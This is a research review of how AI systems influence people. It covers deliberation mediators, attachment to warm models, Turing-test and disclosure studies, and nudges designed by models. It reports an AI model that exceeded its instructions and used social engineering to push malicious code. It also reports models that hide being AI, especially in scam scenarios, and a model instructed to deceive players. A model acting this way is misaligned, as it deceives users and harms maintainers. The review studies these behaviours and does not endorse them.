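In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández examines the idea of democracy built into the Habermas Machine. The choice of voting rule clearly reflects such an idea. Suppose Chloe really prefers A to B. Comparing drafts in pairs then selects A, which is Ben's last choice. A rule that protects the least satisfied member would select B, the only draft that nobody ranks last. Both rules are defensible, and the operator decides which one applies. Tessler and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the rule is explicit and an operator could use it to give minorities more say. Members can also reject a statement, but they vote only on the drafts they see, and the original system did nothing to ensure that those drafts covered the range of opinion.

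Other influences are harder to see than a voting rule. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve social media posts while preserving their meaning. The models still tilted the posts, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. Argyle and colleagues checked that the rephrasing assistant's rewordings kept to the same topics, but the rewordings could still have changed how strongly a message took a side. If GPT-3 did tilt the messages, the effect was too small to show up in people's views on gun policy.

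Small tilts could add up when people keep reading each other's edited posts. In the simplest version of a mathematical model by Tsirtsis and colleagues, the long-run shift in average opinion equals the tilt from a single edit multiplied by

(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

Here λ is the weight people give to their original opinion, and *m* is the share of an opinion that survives editing. Suppose average opinion is 50 out of 100 and the editor moves every post a fifth of the way towards 70, which raises a post at 50 by 4 points. With λ = 0.3 and *m* = 0.8, the multiplier is about 1.6, so average opinion ends up 6.4 points higher. This assumes that everyone uses the editor and has the same λ. Nobody has measured such a build-up on a real platform.

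An operator can also introduce a slant with a single instruction. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced X's "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok adds context to users' posts, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. The added context tended to support pro-life posts more than pro-choice posts. The researchers traced this to one instruction in X's published prompt to provide insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

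### Managing an exchange and steering its outcome

A mediator manages an exchange when it helps people speak, listen or think, and steers it when it changes what they decide. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) tested a clear case of managing with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups. Before the discussion, some participants talked to a chatbot that helped them examine their own views without directing them. Their groups then scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on an index of discussion quality than groups with no preparation. They also deliberated better than groups whose members had reflected alone.

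A model that facilitates a group discussion can influence the group's decision without anyone intending it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three divided real donations among charities. The larger of the paper's two experiments, with 675 people, compared discussions with and without a model as facilitator. The models did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high. But they reduced the share that went to the Global Fund for Women by 3.8 or 5.5 percentage points, depending on their instructions.

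Transcripts suggest that summarising was partly responsible for the shift. When a facilitator repeated one member's unusual proposal, its numbers became more prominent and may have seemed more legitimate. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the size of the shift needs confirming.

Participants were poorly placed to judge how the facilitator affected their discussions. They preferred having one, and many said it made sure everyone was heard, but members' shares of the conversation were as unequal as before. Satisfaction and levels of agreement therefore cannot show whether a mediator is neutral. To find out, an organiser would have to randomly assign similar groups to different mediators, or to none, and compare their decisions.

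Such checks will matter more as governments adopt these tools. The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) reports that a Stanford team launched an online deliberation platform with the government of Washington, DC, and planned another pilot. Weinberg (2026) argues that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI. Institutions may also struggle to get a representative group to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially those already sceptical of AI. If those people stay away, even a neutral mediator will produce a statement that leaves out their views.

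## Reading people, forming attachments and passing as human

Many people return to the same chatbot every day, sometimes for company. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the contests between models and professional persuaders, also studies these longer relationships and whether people can tell when they are talking to a machine. According to AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), more than 80,000 people have taken part in its research on influence over two years.

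### A month with a warm or a cold model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half the conversations were randomly assigned to personal and emotional topics and half to British policy. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant.

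The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector rather than a prompt, because users can talk a model out of prompted warmth and it is hard to ask for exactly half as much. A model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another list, which the researchers trained so that adding it to the model's own numbers makes the replies encourage a closer relationship with the user. Adding the whole vector produced the warmest version, adding part of it produced a milder one, and subtracting it produced the coldest. In a check with 297 people, relationship-seeking behaviour increased steadily as more of the vector was added, and the replies remained coherent.

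After every conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the model was. Once a week they answered questions about attachment, mainly how sad they felt when conversations ended. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. Its figures are averages over the month, except for the last row, which was measured at the end.

| Rating from 0 to 100 | Warm versions compared with cold |
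|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 points |
| Likeable | +5.4 points |
| Helpful | +0.2 points (not statistically significant) |
| Sad when conversations end | +6.0 points |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 points |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |

In the first session, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Slightly more than half of this change came from higher ratings of the cold models, and the rest from ratings of the warm ones falling by about 3 points. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones.

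Kirk and colleagues explain this with a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. The pleasure of an activity often fades with repetition while the urge to continue remains, as when someone keeps checking a phone that no longer entertains them. Participants felt less understood by the model as the weeks passed, which is some evidence against the more benign explanation that novelty was wearing off as the attachment deepened, as it does in a good friendship.

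The evidence is stronger that warm models made people more attached overall than that they made attachment grow faster. The difference in growth was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model.

The researchers also recorded whether people gave up some of their time at the end to say goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to a model only once. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups, and warm models did not produce significantly more goodbyes than cold ones.

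About 23% of participants grew sadder about losing the model while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional.

The warm models briefly improved people's mood but had no measurable effect on their emotional or social health after a month. People who had discussed emotional topics ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

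People liked the moderately warm version best and became most attached to it, while the warmest version put some of them off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the most appealing level of warmth. Developers often train models on people's ratings of single conversations, where warmth is most attractive.

The warm models also changed one of participants' beliefs without being instructed to argue for it. After four weeks, participants who had used them scored 4.9 points higher on belief that AI really is conscious than those who had used the cold models. A single conversation had no such effect.

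### Getting people to reveal secrets

A persuader can also benefit from learning what someone would prefer to keep private. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen described guessing games in which 16,000 people talked to AI systems that tried to obtain secret information. Players had an incentive to withhold it if their partner was an AI. Gausen called the models "superhuman" at extracting secrets but gave no scores, so the size of their advantage is hard to judge.

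These games probably measure two abilities, since a model might succeed by asking good questions or by seeming human enough that the other player sees no reason to be careful. Either ability would be useful to a fraudster. Models have also tried to manipulate people without being asked. AISI reports that in the summer of 2026, a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its instructions and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

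### Whether persuasion requires understanding the listener

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for understanding what another person knows and wants. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested whether a good persuader needs it, using a game in which a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals.

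Each of the three proposals affects three outcomes, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, and the listener knows only five. In one example about AI policy, the persuader wants proposal A, while the listener leans towards C and cares about fast development and safety. The persuader can win by revealing that A speeds up development and C reduces safety. Revealing everything would fail because the listener would learn that B is better still. A good player therefore asks what the listener knows and values before deciding what to reveal.

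In the first experiment, the listener was a simple program that answered questions truthfully but gave no other information, and only relevant facts could change its choice. In the second, people played the listener, with preferences the researchers gave them. The table shows how often OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and human persuaders succeeded when they had to find out for themselves what the listener knew and preferred.

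| Listener | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% |
| Person playing a role | 51% | 34% |

o3 could use information about the listener but did not collect it effectively. It did no better against the program than a player revealing facts at random. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts. When the researchers told persuaders what the program knew and wanted, o3's success rate rose to 65%, compared with 22% for the humans.

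This weakness mattered much less with human listeners. The 17-point lead in the table comes from only 87 games and could be due to chance, but o3 clearly did better than random disclosure. In a third experiment, which measured changes in people's real beliefs, o3 again outperformed human persuaders, although the lead was statistically significant only when both had information about the listener.

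Moore and colleagues suggest that people, unlike the program, volunteer information and respond to rhetoric. If so, a model can persuade them without working out what they are thinking, which would also help explain why personalisation added so little in the British experiments.

The experiments are less conclusive about whether models can take another mind into account when planning. Moore and colleagues tested one model, from April 2025, and acknowledge that its failure might reflect a more general difficulty with planning or with such an uncooperative partner. In the second experiment, they excluded 182 of 413 games because the listener's first choice did not match the assigned preferences.

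### Passing as human

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to identify the person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this test with 284 participants, who talked to both partners at once for five minutes. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of games when it was prompted to act like an introverted young person who uses internet slang, and in 36% without that persona.

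That result is now mainly of historical interest. *RogueAI* (2026) describes passing such tests in casual settings as routine for current models. People struggle to identify models partly because they tend to ask the wrong questions. Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, but they were most accurate when they typed something strange or tried to override the model's instructions.

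Outside a game, someone who is unsure whether they are talking to an AI could ask directly. For *RealityTest* (2026), AISI researchers asked 784 people from 49 countries to write or record what they would say to find out. Only 31% of the responses were direct questions. Others were questions about the partner's life ("Are you married?") or requests for something a chatbot might be unable to do, such as a video call.

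The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models playing roles such as customer service agents. Across the text models, the share of replies that clearly disclosed that the speaker was an AI ranged from 8% to 92%. OpenAI's older GPT-4o disclosed this in 13% of cases and its newer GPT-5.1 in 86%, so developers can evidently make models disclose it more often. The test counted evasive answers together with claims to be human, so a reply that failed to disclose was not necessarily a lie. The phrasing of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model.

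A single instruction to conceal being an AI also reduced disclosure below 30%, even in the models that had disclosed most often. AISI's online summary, *RealityTest*, adds that even without an instruction about disclosure, models disclosed less often in scenarios involving deception, such as scams and fake dating profiles, than in customer service. Asking a model whether it is an AI is therefore least reliable where a false answer would do the most harm.

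### Arguing less with a machine

Because the model's own answer is unreliable, lawmakers have begun to require disclosure. But *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people were less sceptical when they knew their partner was an AI.

Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. In fact, a model wrote all the replies and tried to move everyone away from their initial view. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

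The explanation seems to be that people saw little point in arguing with an AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many described its position as fixed or thought it couldn't really hold an opinion. People often defend their view to another person in the hope of changing that person's mind. They have less reason to do so with an AI, so they produce fewer arguments against what it says.

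Tomaino's account includes no effect sizes, and people may defend their politics more readily than their exercise routines. Boissin, Costello and colleagues found that a model was about equally effective at debunking conspiracy theories whether or not people knew it was an AI. The evidence gives little reason to expect an AI label to protect people from persuasion, though it does not establish that the label generally makes a model more persuasive.

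A label can still prevent impersonation and help people decide what to reveal, as in the games where players had a reason to keep secrets from an AI. But it doesn't necessarily make them cautious. Participants in the month-long study knew they were using an AI, yet on average they rated their comfort with sharing personal information with it at 68 out of 100.

Information about a model's purpose may be more useful. When DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people that ChatGPT was biased against their side, it became less persuasive. A notice that a political party runs a chatbot to win votes would similarly give people a reason to question its arguments. But it would not remove the persuasive effect entirely, since voters in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew the model would try to persuade them and still changed their minds.

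People also struggle to recognise deception when they have been warned about it. In a pilot study for *RogueAI*, visitors to a public exhibit in Italy questioned two models, one of which had instructions to deceive them. They identified the deceptive model in 56.6% of 415 sessions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Its answers tended to be shorter, more hedged and less helpful, but players did not use these clues.

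## Energy-saving messages, exercise prompts and carbon offsets: nudges made by models

Governments and energy companies already send millions of reminders, usage reports and letters, and they could have a model write a different one for each recipient. Whether this is worth doing depends partly on how well the standard messages work, and behavioural scientists disagree about that.

### How much ordinary nudges achieve

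*What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) describes a 2022 meta-analysis in which Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications. The average effect was 0.43 SD, slightly larger than the 0.36 SD effect of one open conversation about universal basic income.

An average of published results is too high if researchers and journals prefer striking findings. If 20 teams each test a reminder that does nothing, one or two will see a sizeable benefit by chance. If only those teams publish, readers will conclude that the reminder works.

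Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They looked for two signs of missing results: a shortage of results that were not statistically significant, and larger effects in small studies than in large ones. They then estimated what the average effect would be without publication bias.

| Type of nudge | Example | Average effect before correction | After correction |
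|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A report on electricity use | 0.25 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Structure | A default | 0.58 SD | 0.12 SD |
| Assistance | A reminder | 0.22 SD | 0.01 SD |
| All nudges | | 0.43 SD | 0.04 SD |

The paper's title sounds more conclusive than its overall result. Across all nudges, the data fitted a small average effect about as well as no effect. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.11 SD and the evidence weakly favoured a real effect. Among the three types, the evidence against an average effect was strong only for information nudges. Results also varied between studies more than chance would explain, so some nudges may work well even where the average is near zero. The research blog Data Colada objects to averaging such different interventions, and *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*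 (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar case.

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided the problem of missing results by obtaining every trial from two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural interventions for government. They analysed 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, and compared them with trials published in academic journals. Nudges raised the share of people who did what was encouraged by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the government trials. They estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap.

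A small trial can detect only a large effect. In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) reported that the typical group in an academic trial had 484 people, compared with 10,006 in a government one. With 484 people, a trial can reliably detect an effect of about 6 percentage points or more. If the true effect is 1.4 points, such a trial will usually miss it, and will reach statistical significance mainly when chance has exaggerated the effect.

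The 1.4 percentage point figure is a benchmark for letters, emails and reminders, because the analysis left out the only government trial that changed a default. It amounts to 14 more people per 1,000, which can still be good value when rewording a letter costs almost nothing.

### From meter readings to a message

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, tested whether a model could improve on a standard usage report. They recruited 233 students living in dormitories at Tsinghua University in Beijing. For four weeks the students only recorded their electricity and hot-water use. Then a chatbot on the messaging app WeChat sent each of them one message a week for five weeks, from December 2024 to January 2025.

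Everyone received a report that showed their recent use and compared it with that of participants of the same gender and level of education. The researchers randomly assigned students to three versions:

| Group | Students | Weekly message |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 77 | The report as text, which students opened with a link and a personal code |
| Image | 78 | The same report as an image in the chat |
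| Personalised | 78 | The same image, plus suggestions from a model |

For the personalised group, the software produced each message in four stages:

1. It summarised the student's latest readings and how they had changed.
2. It updated a profile of the student, which drew on a survey from before the trial, earlier suggestions and any comments the student had sent.
3. One model searched for suitable suggestions in a library that the researchers had compiled from 3,219 public documents. The system added ideas that a model generated from its own knowledge, then selected the most feasible and relevant ones with the greatest likely savings.
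4. A model from OpenAI's o1 family turned the selected suggestions into plain advice, set them in an everyday scene and translated the likely saving into familiar terms.

In an invented example, a student might learn that her room used 3.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day this week, up from 2.9 the week before. The message could suggest that she shut down her computer and screen when she goes to dinner, and add that this might save about 3 kWh a month, enough to boil a full kettle about 20 times. If she replied that the computer has to stay on for her coursework, the next message could suggest something else.

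### Less electricity, and perhaps less hot water

The table shows the results after the researchers adjusted for differences between the students. The savings are relative to the four weeks before the messages began.

| Group | Electricity per room per day | Electricity saved | Hot water saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2.58 kWh | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Image | 2.53 kWh | 16.0% | 11.5% |
| Personalised | 2.03 kWh | 32.4% | 14.1% |

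Rooms in the personalised group used 0.56 kWh a day less than those in the text group (p = 0.014). If the messages made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 14 of every 1,000 trials. The comparison with the image group is more informative because both groups saw the report in the same layout. The personalised group used 0.49 kWh a day less than the image group (p = 0.023), so the suggestions, rather than the layout, seem to have reduced energy use.

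The advantage over the text group appeared in the first week and had levelled off by the second. Over five weeks, it totalled about 20 kWh per room.

The personalised group used about 22% less electricity than a group that was already receiving feedback. This is a large effect, since the same team's earlier paper puts the savings from nudges at 1% to 15%. The analysis included fewer than 60 students per group on average, so the result could have been statistically significant partly because chance exaggerated the effect, as in the small academic trials. A larger trial might well find a smaller saving.

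The hot-water result is less certain. Students in the personalised group used 3.6 litres less hot water a day than those in the text group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.087). They used only 1.0 litre less than the image group (p = 0.627), so the study gives little evidence that the suggestions themselves saved hot water. Li and colleagues point out that a shorter shower in winter reduces comfort, while switching off a light does not.

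Electricity use fell in all three groups. Because every student received some kind of message, the trial cannot show how much of that fall the reports caused. The 14.1% saving in the text group may be partly due to the weather or the end of term.

### Personalised advice or just advice

The image group received a report without advice, the personalised group received one with personalised advice, and no group received one with generic advice. The trial therefore shows that adding the suggestions reduced electricity use, but not that tailoring them to each student helped. A fixed list of tips, such as turning off the lights and unplugging chargers, might have worked as well and would have cost far less to produce.

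The texts give some reason to suspect this. In the researchers' topic analysis, language about planning made up 19.2% of the personalised messages and 0.4% of the others. Plans for when and how to act also did well in the petition experiments, and a person can write one plan that suits most students. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a package and cannot say which part worked. They could have isolated personalisation by sending some students suggestions the model wrote for someone else.

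Missing data could also have biased the results. The researchers excluded students if more than 40% of their daily entries during the five weeks were missing or invalid, which left 169 of the 233 for electricity and 166 for hot water. Excluding this many students can undo the balance that random assignment creates. If students who ignored the personalised advice also stopped reporting, for example, the advice would look more effective than it was. Exclusion rates were similar across groups, and the electricity result held up when the researchers tested how much selective dropout could have distorted it. These checks make serious distortion less likely but do not rule it out.

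The students also reported their own data. Every day they looked up their meter readings and shower bills on a university website and entered them in the chatbot. In a pilot study, the researchers had compared these entries with screenshots and found no systematic errors, so they stopped asking for screenshots in the main trial. A student who wanted to appear thrifty could still have entered a lower number, although invented readings would have had to stay consistent from week to week. Figures taken directly from the university would have shown whether the entries were accurate.

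Before each message went out, a researcher checked its suggestions for anything unsafe, unhygienic or unethical. The researcher found no problems and changed nothing, so the checks did not make the advice more effective. But the personalised group received only about 390 messages, and a sample of that size could by chance contain no unsafe ones even if the true rate were roughly one in 130. An energy company that wrote to a million households would have to either pay for checking or accept a risk of unsafe advice that this trial was too small to measure.

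### Cost, persistence and who responded

The model's output cost about $8 per student for the five weeks, while the electricity and water saved were worth about $2 at the university's prices. The computation used at most 0.3 kWh per student, a small fraction of the energy saved. Prices for a given quality of model have fallen quickly since the trial, and a cheaper model might write equally useful advice, so the trial's loss is weak evidence of what such a scheme would cost now.

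It is unclear how long the savings lasted. Three months after the trial, students in the text and personalised groups reported little change in their habits, but the researchers had no meter readings to confirm this. Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Beyond Bias*, conclude from several areas of research that when a behaviour takes continued effort, informational interventions tend to lose their effect after they stop. This applies to some ways of saving energy, such as taking shorter showers, which a student has to choose to do every day, but less to switching off the lights, which can become a habit.

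Li and colleagues also used statistical models to estimate which students responded most. The models predicted the largest effects among students who already cared more about the environment and had more money to live on. This is an exploratory result from a small sample, but it resembles the finding on petitions, where conversations mainly got existing supporters to act.

### The same team's study of intentions

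Before the trial, the team tested a similar idea with a questionnaire, reported in *Potential of large language model-powered nudges for promoting daily water and energy conservation* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2025). They collected 1,515 responses from university students, of which 1,416 were valid. One group saw no nudge, a second saw an example of a usage report, and a third saw a report with suggestions from a model. The students then rated their intention to save water and energy.

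The average scores were 3.63, 3.79 and 3.93 out of 5. The report raised intentions by 0.16 points, and the language model's suggestions raised them by another 0.14, nearly doubling the effect. The 18.0% increase highlighted in the paper's abstract is the largest that a statistical model predicted for any individual. The average increase was about 8%.

Even the average score needs careful interpretation, because it combined willingness to read the messages, attention to one's own usage and willingness to take action. A student who only became more interested in the reports would have raised it. When students ranked the parts of the message by importance, they put the model's suggestions last. A designer who followed that ranking would have dropped the part that seems to have saved electricity in the later trial.

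People usually do less than they intend. Here a modest change in intention preceded a large measured saving, although the two studies used different students and measures. Five rounds of advice based on real readings may be much more useful than one example in a questionnaire.

### Choosing a type of exercise message

The software in the dormitory trial both chose what to suggest and worded the suggestion. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a 30-day trial that separated these two tasks, using messages that encouraged people to walk more. Of the 93 people who enrolled, 54 took part actively. Each day they answered questions about their mood, confidence and day, received a message and rated it from 1 to 5.

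Of the four types of message, one asked people to reflect on their recent activity, one stressed the benefits of exercise, one stressed the harm of inactivity, and one compared recipients with other people. Some messages came from fixed templates, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the rest.

On some days an algorithm called a contextual bandit chose the type of message. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines has to divide her money between the one that has paid best so far and others that might turn out better. The algorithm estimates the rating each type will receive, with a range of uncertainty. Each day it draws a plausible rating for each type from its range and sends the type with the highest draw. It updates the estimates after the person rates the message. A type that has done badly in only a few attempts still has a wide range, so the algorithm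 sometimes tries it again.

The researchers intended the algorithm to take account of each person's situation, but the formula they describe barely allows this. It predicts a rating by adding two parts:

predicted rating = effect of the person's situation + effect of the message type

Suppose the estimated effect is 3.3 for a message about benefits and 2.7 for one about harms. If a confident mood adds 0.4 to both predictions and a discouraged mood subtracts 0.4 from both, the message about benefits leads by 0.6 in either mood. The algorithm could therefore learn which type of message people liked best overall, but not that one type suits confident days and another suits discouraged ones. To learn that, it would need a separate effect for each combination of mood and message type.

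Every day, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five methods:

| Who chose the type | Who wrote the message | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Template | 2.62 |
| Algorithm | Template | 2.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 3.79 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with the last ten days' history | GPT-4 Turbo | 3.89 |
| Algorithm | GPT-4 Turbo | 3.79 |

People clearly preferred the model's messages, by about one point on a five-point scale. Combining the algorithm with the model did no better than using the model alone, although it required less text in the prompt and made the choice of message type easier to inspect. Giving the model a history of earlier messages and ratings made no clear difference. This is evidence against the idea that the dormitory messages worked because the system used information from previous weeks, but it is weak because ratings don't measure behaviour.

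Song and colleagues note that the model's messages were also much longer than the templates. Participants may have preferred them for the extra detail, whether or not it was personal. A fairer comparison would use well-written templates of the same length.

The trial also provides little evidence about exercise. The messages encouraged people to reach a daily step count, but the paper reports no results on steps. Only 28 people completed matching surveys of motivation at the start and end, and their answers showed no clear change. The final survey coincided with university exams, and one participant wrote that exercise was "too precious to even think about right now". Even if the messages got people to walk more at first, the effect might not have lasted. Song and colleagues cite an earlier trial, HeartSteps, in which prompts increased step counts immediately but had less effect as the weeks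 went on.

### A chatbot against a good leaflet

The dormitory trial did not compare the model with a strong conventional alternative. *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that did, with parents who were hesitant about vaccinating their children against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes several cancers. The chatbots argued for the vaccine, which is closer to persuasion than to a nudge, but the comparison is relevant to both.

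The researchers randomly assigned parents to one of two chatbots, to official public health material or to no message. One chatbot wrote in its usual style, with long replies and bullet points, and the other gave short, informal answers. The public health material was about 600 words long, and the chatbots wrote about as much. Parents had to spend at least three minutes chatting or reading.

The early version of the paper covers 930 parents. Compared with no message, the informal chatbot immediately raised parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating by 7.1 points out of 100, and the other chatbot raised it by 10.3. The official material did at least as well as either chatbot, raising it by about 12 points. After 45 days, the official material still had an effect of 7.4 points, but neither chatbot had a statistically significant effect.

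The final version, published in *JAMA Network Open* in June 2026, covers 1,297 parents. According to ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026), the informal chatbot still had an effect after 15 days in this larger sample, unlike in the early version. By 45 days, only the official material still had an effect. None of the messages increased the share of parents who said they had vaccinated their child.

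The lack of vaccinations is partly due to the short time frame, since a parent may need more than 45 days to decide and get an appointment. But in the early version, the messages also did not increase clicks on a booking link, which parents could have followed immediately.

The trial would have looked like a success for chatbots if it had not included the official material. "It would have been easy to compare an AI chatbot with no intervention", Sehgal said in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools*. The choice of comparison may explain why other researchers reached a more favourable result. Sehgal and colleagues describe an American trial in which a chatbot outperformed an official brochure by about 4 points. Parents spent an average of twelve minutes with the chatbot but were required to spend only one minute with the brochure.

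Requiring parents to read for three minutes may have made the official material look more effective than it would be in practice. Many people would glance at a leaflet and throw it away, whereas some might continue a conversation that answered their own questions. A health service has to compare the two as people would actually use them.

Hou's *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (2025) reports a trial in Chinese schools in which parents could consult a chatbot whenever they wanted for two weeks. Sehgal and colleagues report that these parents were almost four times as likely as parents without the chatbot to get their daughters vaccinated against HPV or book an appointment. The comparison group received nothing, so a leaflet might have achieved part of this effect, but the result shows that a chatbot can affect what parents do. Most families in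 China pay for this vaccine themselves, and parents who can return with questions about prices and clinics may get more from a chatbot than parents who talk to one for three minutes in a survey.

### Decoys that a model designs

Models can also design the set of options that people choose from. A decoy is an option that the seller does not expect anyone to choose, because it is clearly worse than another option on the list. Its purpose is to make that other option look better. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) gives an example with magazine subscriptions:

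| Option | Price |
|---|---|
| Online access | $59 |
| Print edition (the decoy) | $125 |
| Print edition and online access | $125 |

Without the decoy, a reader has to decide whether the print edition is worth another $66. Adding the decoy lets her see that the last option includes online access for the same price as print alone, which may make it feel like a bargain even though its price and contents haven't changed.

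Maksimenko, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enable Design of Personalized Nudges across Cultures*, used decoy options to encourage air travellers to offset their flights, which means paying for a project that reduces carbon dioxide emissions elsewhere. In an invented example, a booking page offers to offset half of a flight's emissions for $10, three-quarters for $18, or all of them for $18. The three-quarters option is the decoy. Nobody has a reason to buy it, but it makes the full offset look like good value.

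People respond differently to decoys, so a single decoy will not suit everyone. A company would normally need data on many customers' choices to tailor the options. Maksimenko and colleagues instead had models tailor the decoys to individual profiles and cultural contexts, then tested them in a survey of 3,495 people in five countries.

The personalised decoys raised the rate of offsetting in Germany, Singapore and the United States by 3% to 7% compared with a uniform design, but not in China or India. It is unclear from the paper's summary whether these are percentage points or relative increases. If 20 in 100 travellers offset their flights under the uniform design, a gain of 5 percentage points would bring the number to 25, while a relative gain of 5% would bring it to 21.

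Unlike the dormitory trial, this experiment compared a personalised nudge with a standard one of the same kind, so the gain can be attributed to the tailoring. The failure in two of the five countries shows that a company would still need to test a model's designs on real people. To tailor a decoy, a model must predict how a particular person will choose, and it may have learned much more about some populations than others.

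Predicting individual choices is difficult even when a model has a conversation to draw on. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people make six classic decisions in a chat, such as whether to keep an existing investment. They then gave several models each person's demographic details and earlier messages and asked them to predict the decisions. The models reproduced the overall patterns, including people's preference for the option they already had, but their accuracy on individual choices varied across decisions. A model may therefore be more useful for ruling out poor nudge designs before a trial than for choosing the right design for each customer.

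Decoys are also less reliable than their reputation. BIT, which began as the British government's nudge unit, tested the magazine example in an experiment with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. Among people who answered without AI help, the decoy did not increase the share who chose the combined subscription.

The decoy did affect people who had to consult Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash before they answered. When BIT's staff tested the advice themselves, the model correctly identified the print edition as a decoy, but then recommended the combined subscription as the logical choice because it was better than the decoy. Without the decoy, the model tended to warn that the expensive option made the cheap one look good, and so steered people towards the cheap one. About 30% of the people who had to consult the model dropped out, compared with 6% of those without AI, so the groups may have differed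 in other ways.

The same kind of advice reduced some other biases. In one scenario, participants had already paid for a hotel meeting room when a better room became available for free. People were 29 percentage points more likely to stay with the hotel if they had paid a large sum instead of a small one. Among those who consulted the model, the difference was 16 points. So a model's advice can make people less sensitive to one feature of a choice and more sensitive to another.

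In both the magazine and the offset experiments, people only said what they would choose, so those who picked an $18 offset did not have to pay for it. BIT treats such answers as a likely upper limit on what people would do. An airline could measure actual purchases by randomly showing customers different lists on its booking page and counting how many pay. Some critics, however, regard a decoy as manipulative even when the cause is good.

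## When influence by a model is a nudge and when it is manipulation

A decoy on an airline's booking page removes no option and changes no other price, so it is a nudge by Thaler and Sunstein's definition. Critics who call it manipulative object that it makes the full carbon offset look like a bargain without telling the traveller anything about what offsetting is worth. A model can instead argue for a donation, and whether that conversation is a nudge at all depends on where one draws the line between presenting a choice and giving reasons.

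### Giving reasons and shaping choices

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch distinguished rational persuasion from defaults in the essay *To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* Rational persuasion offers people facts and valid arguments to evaluate for themselves, while a default pushes them towards one option without an argument. Both leave people free to choose any alternative, but Hausman and Welch think the default reduces people's autonomy, meaning control over their own evaluations and deliberation.

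On this view, a model that argues for a petition is not nudging. But it can also nudge in the same conversation, for example by mentioning a large donation first so that a smaller one seems modest. Classifying the techniques in a conversation is therefore more useful than classifying the conversation as a whole.

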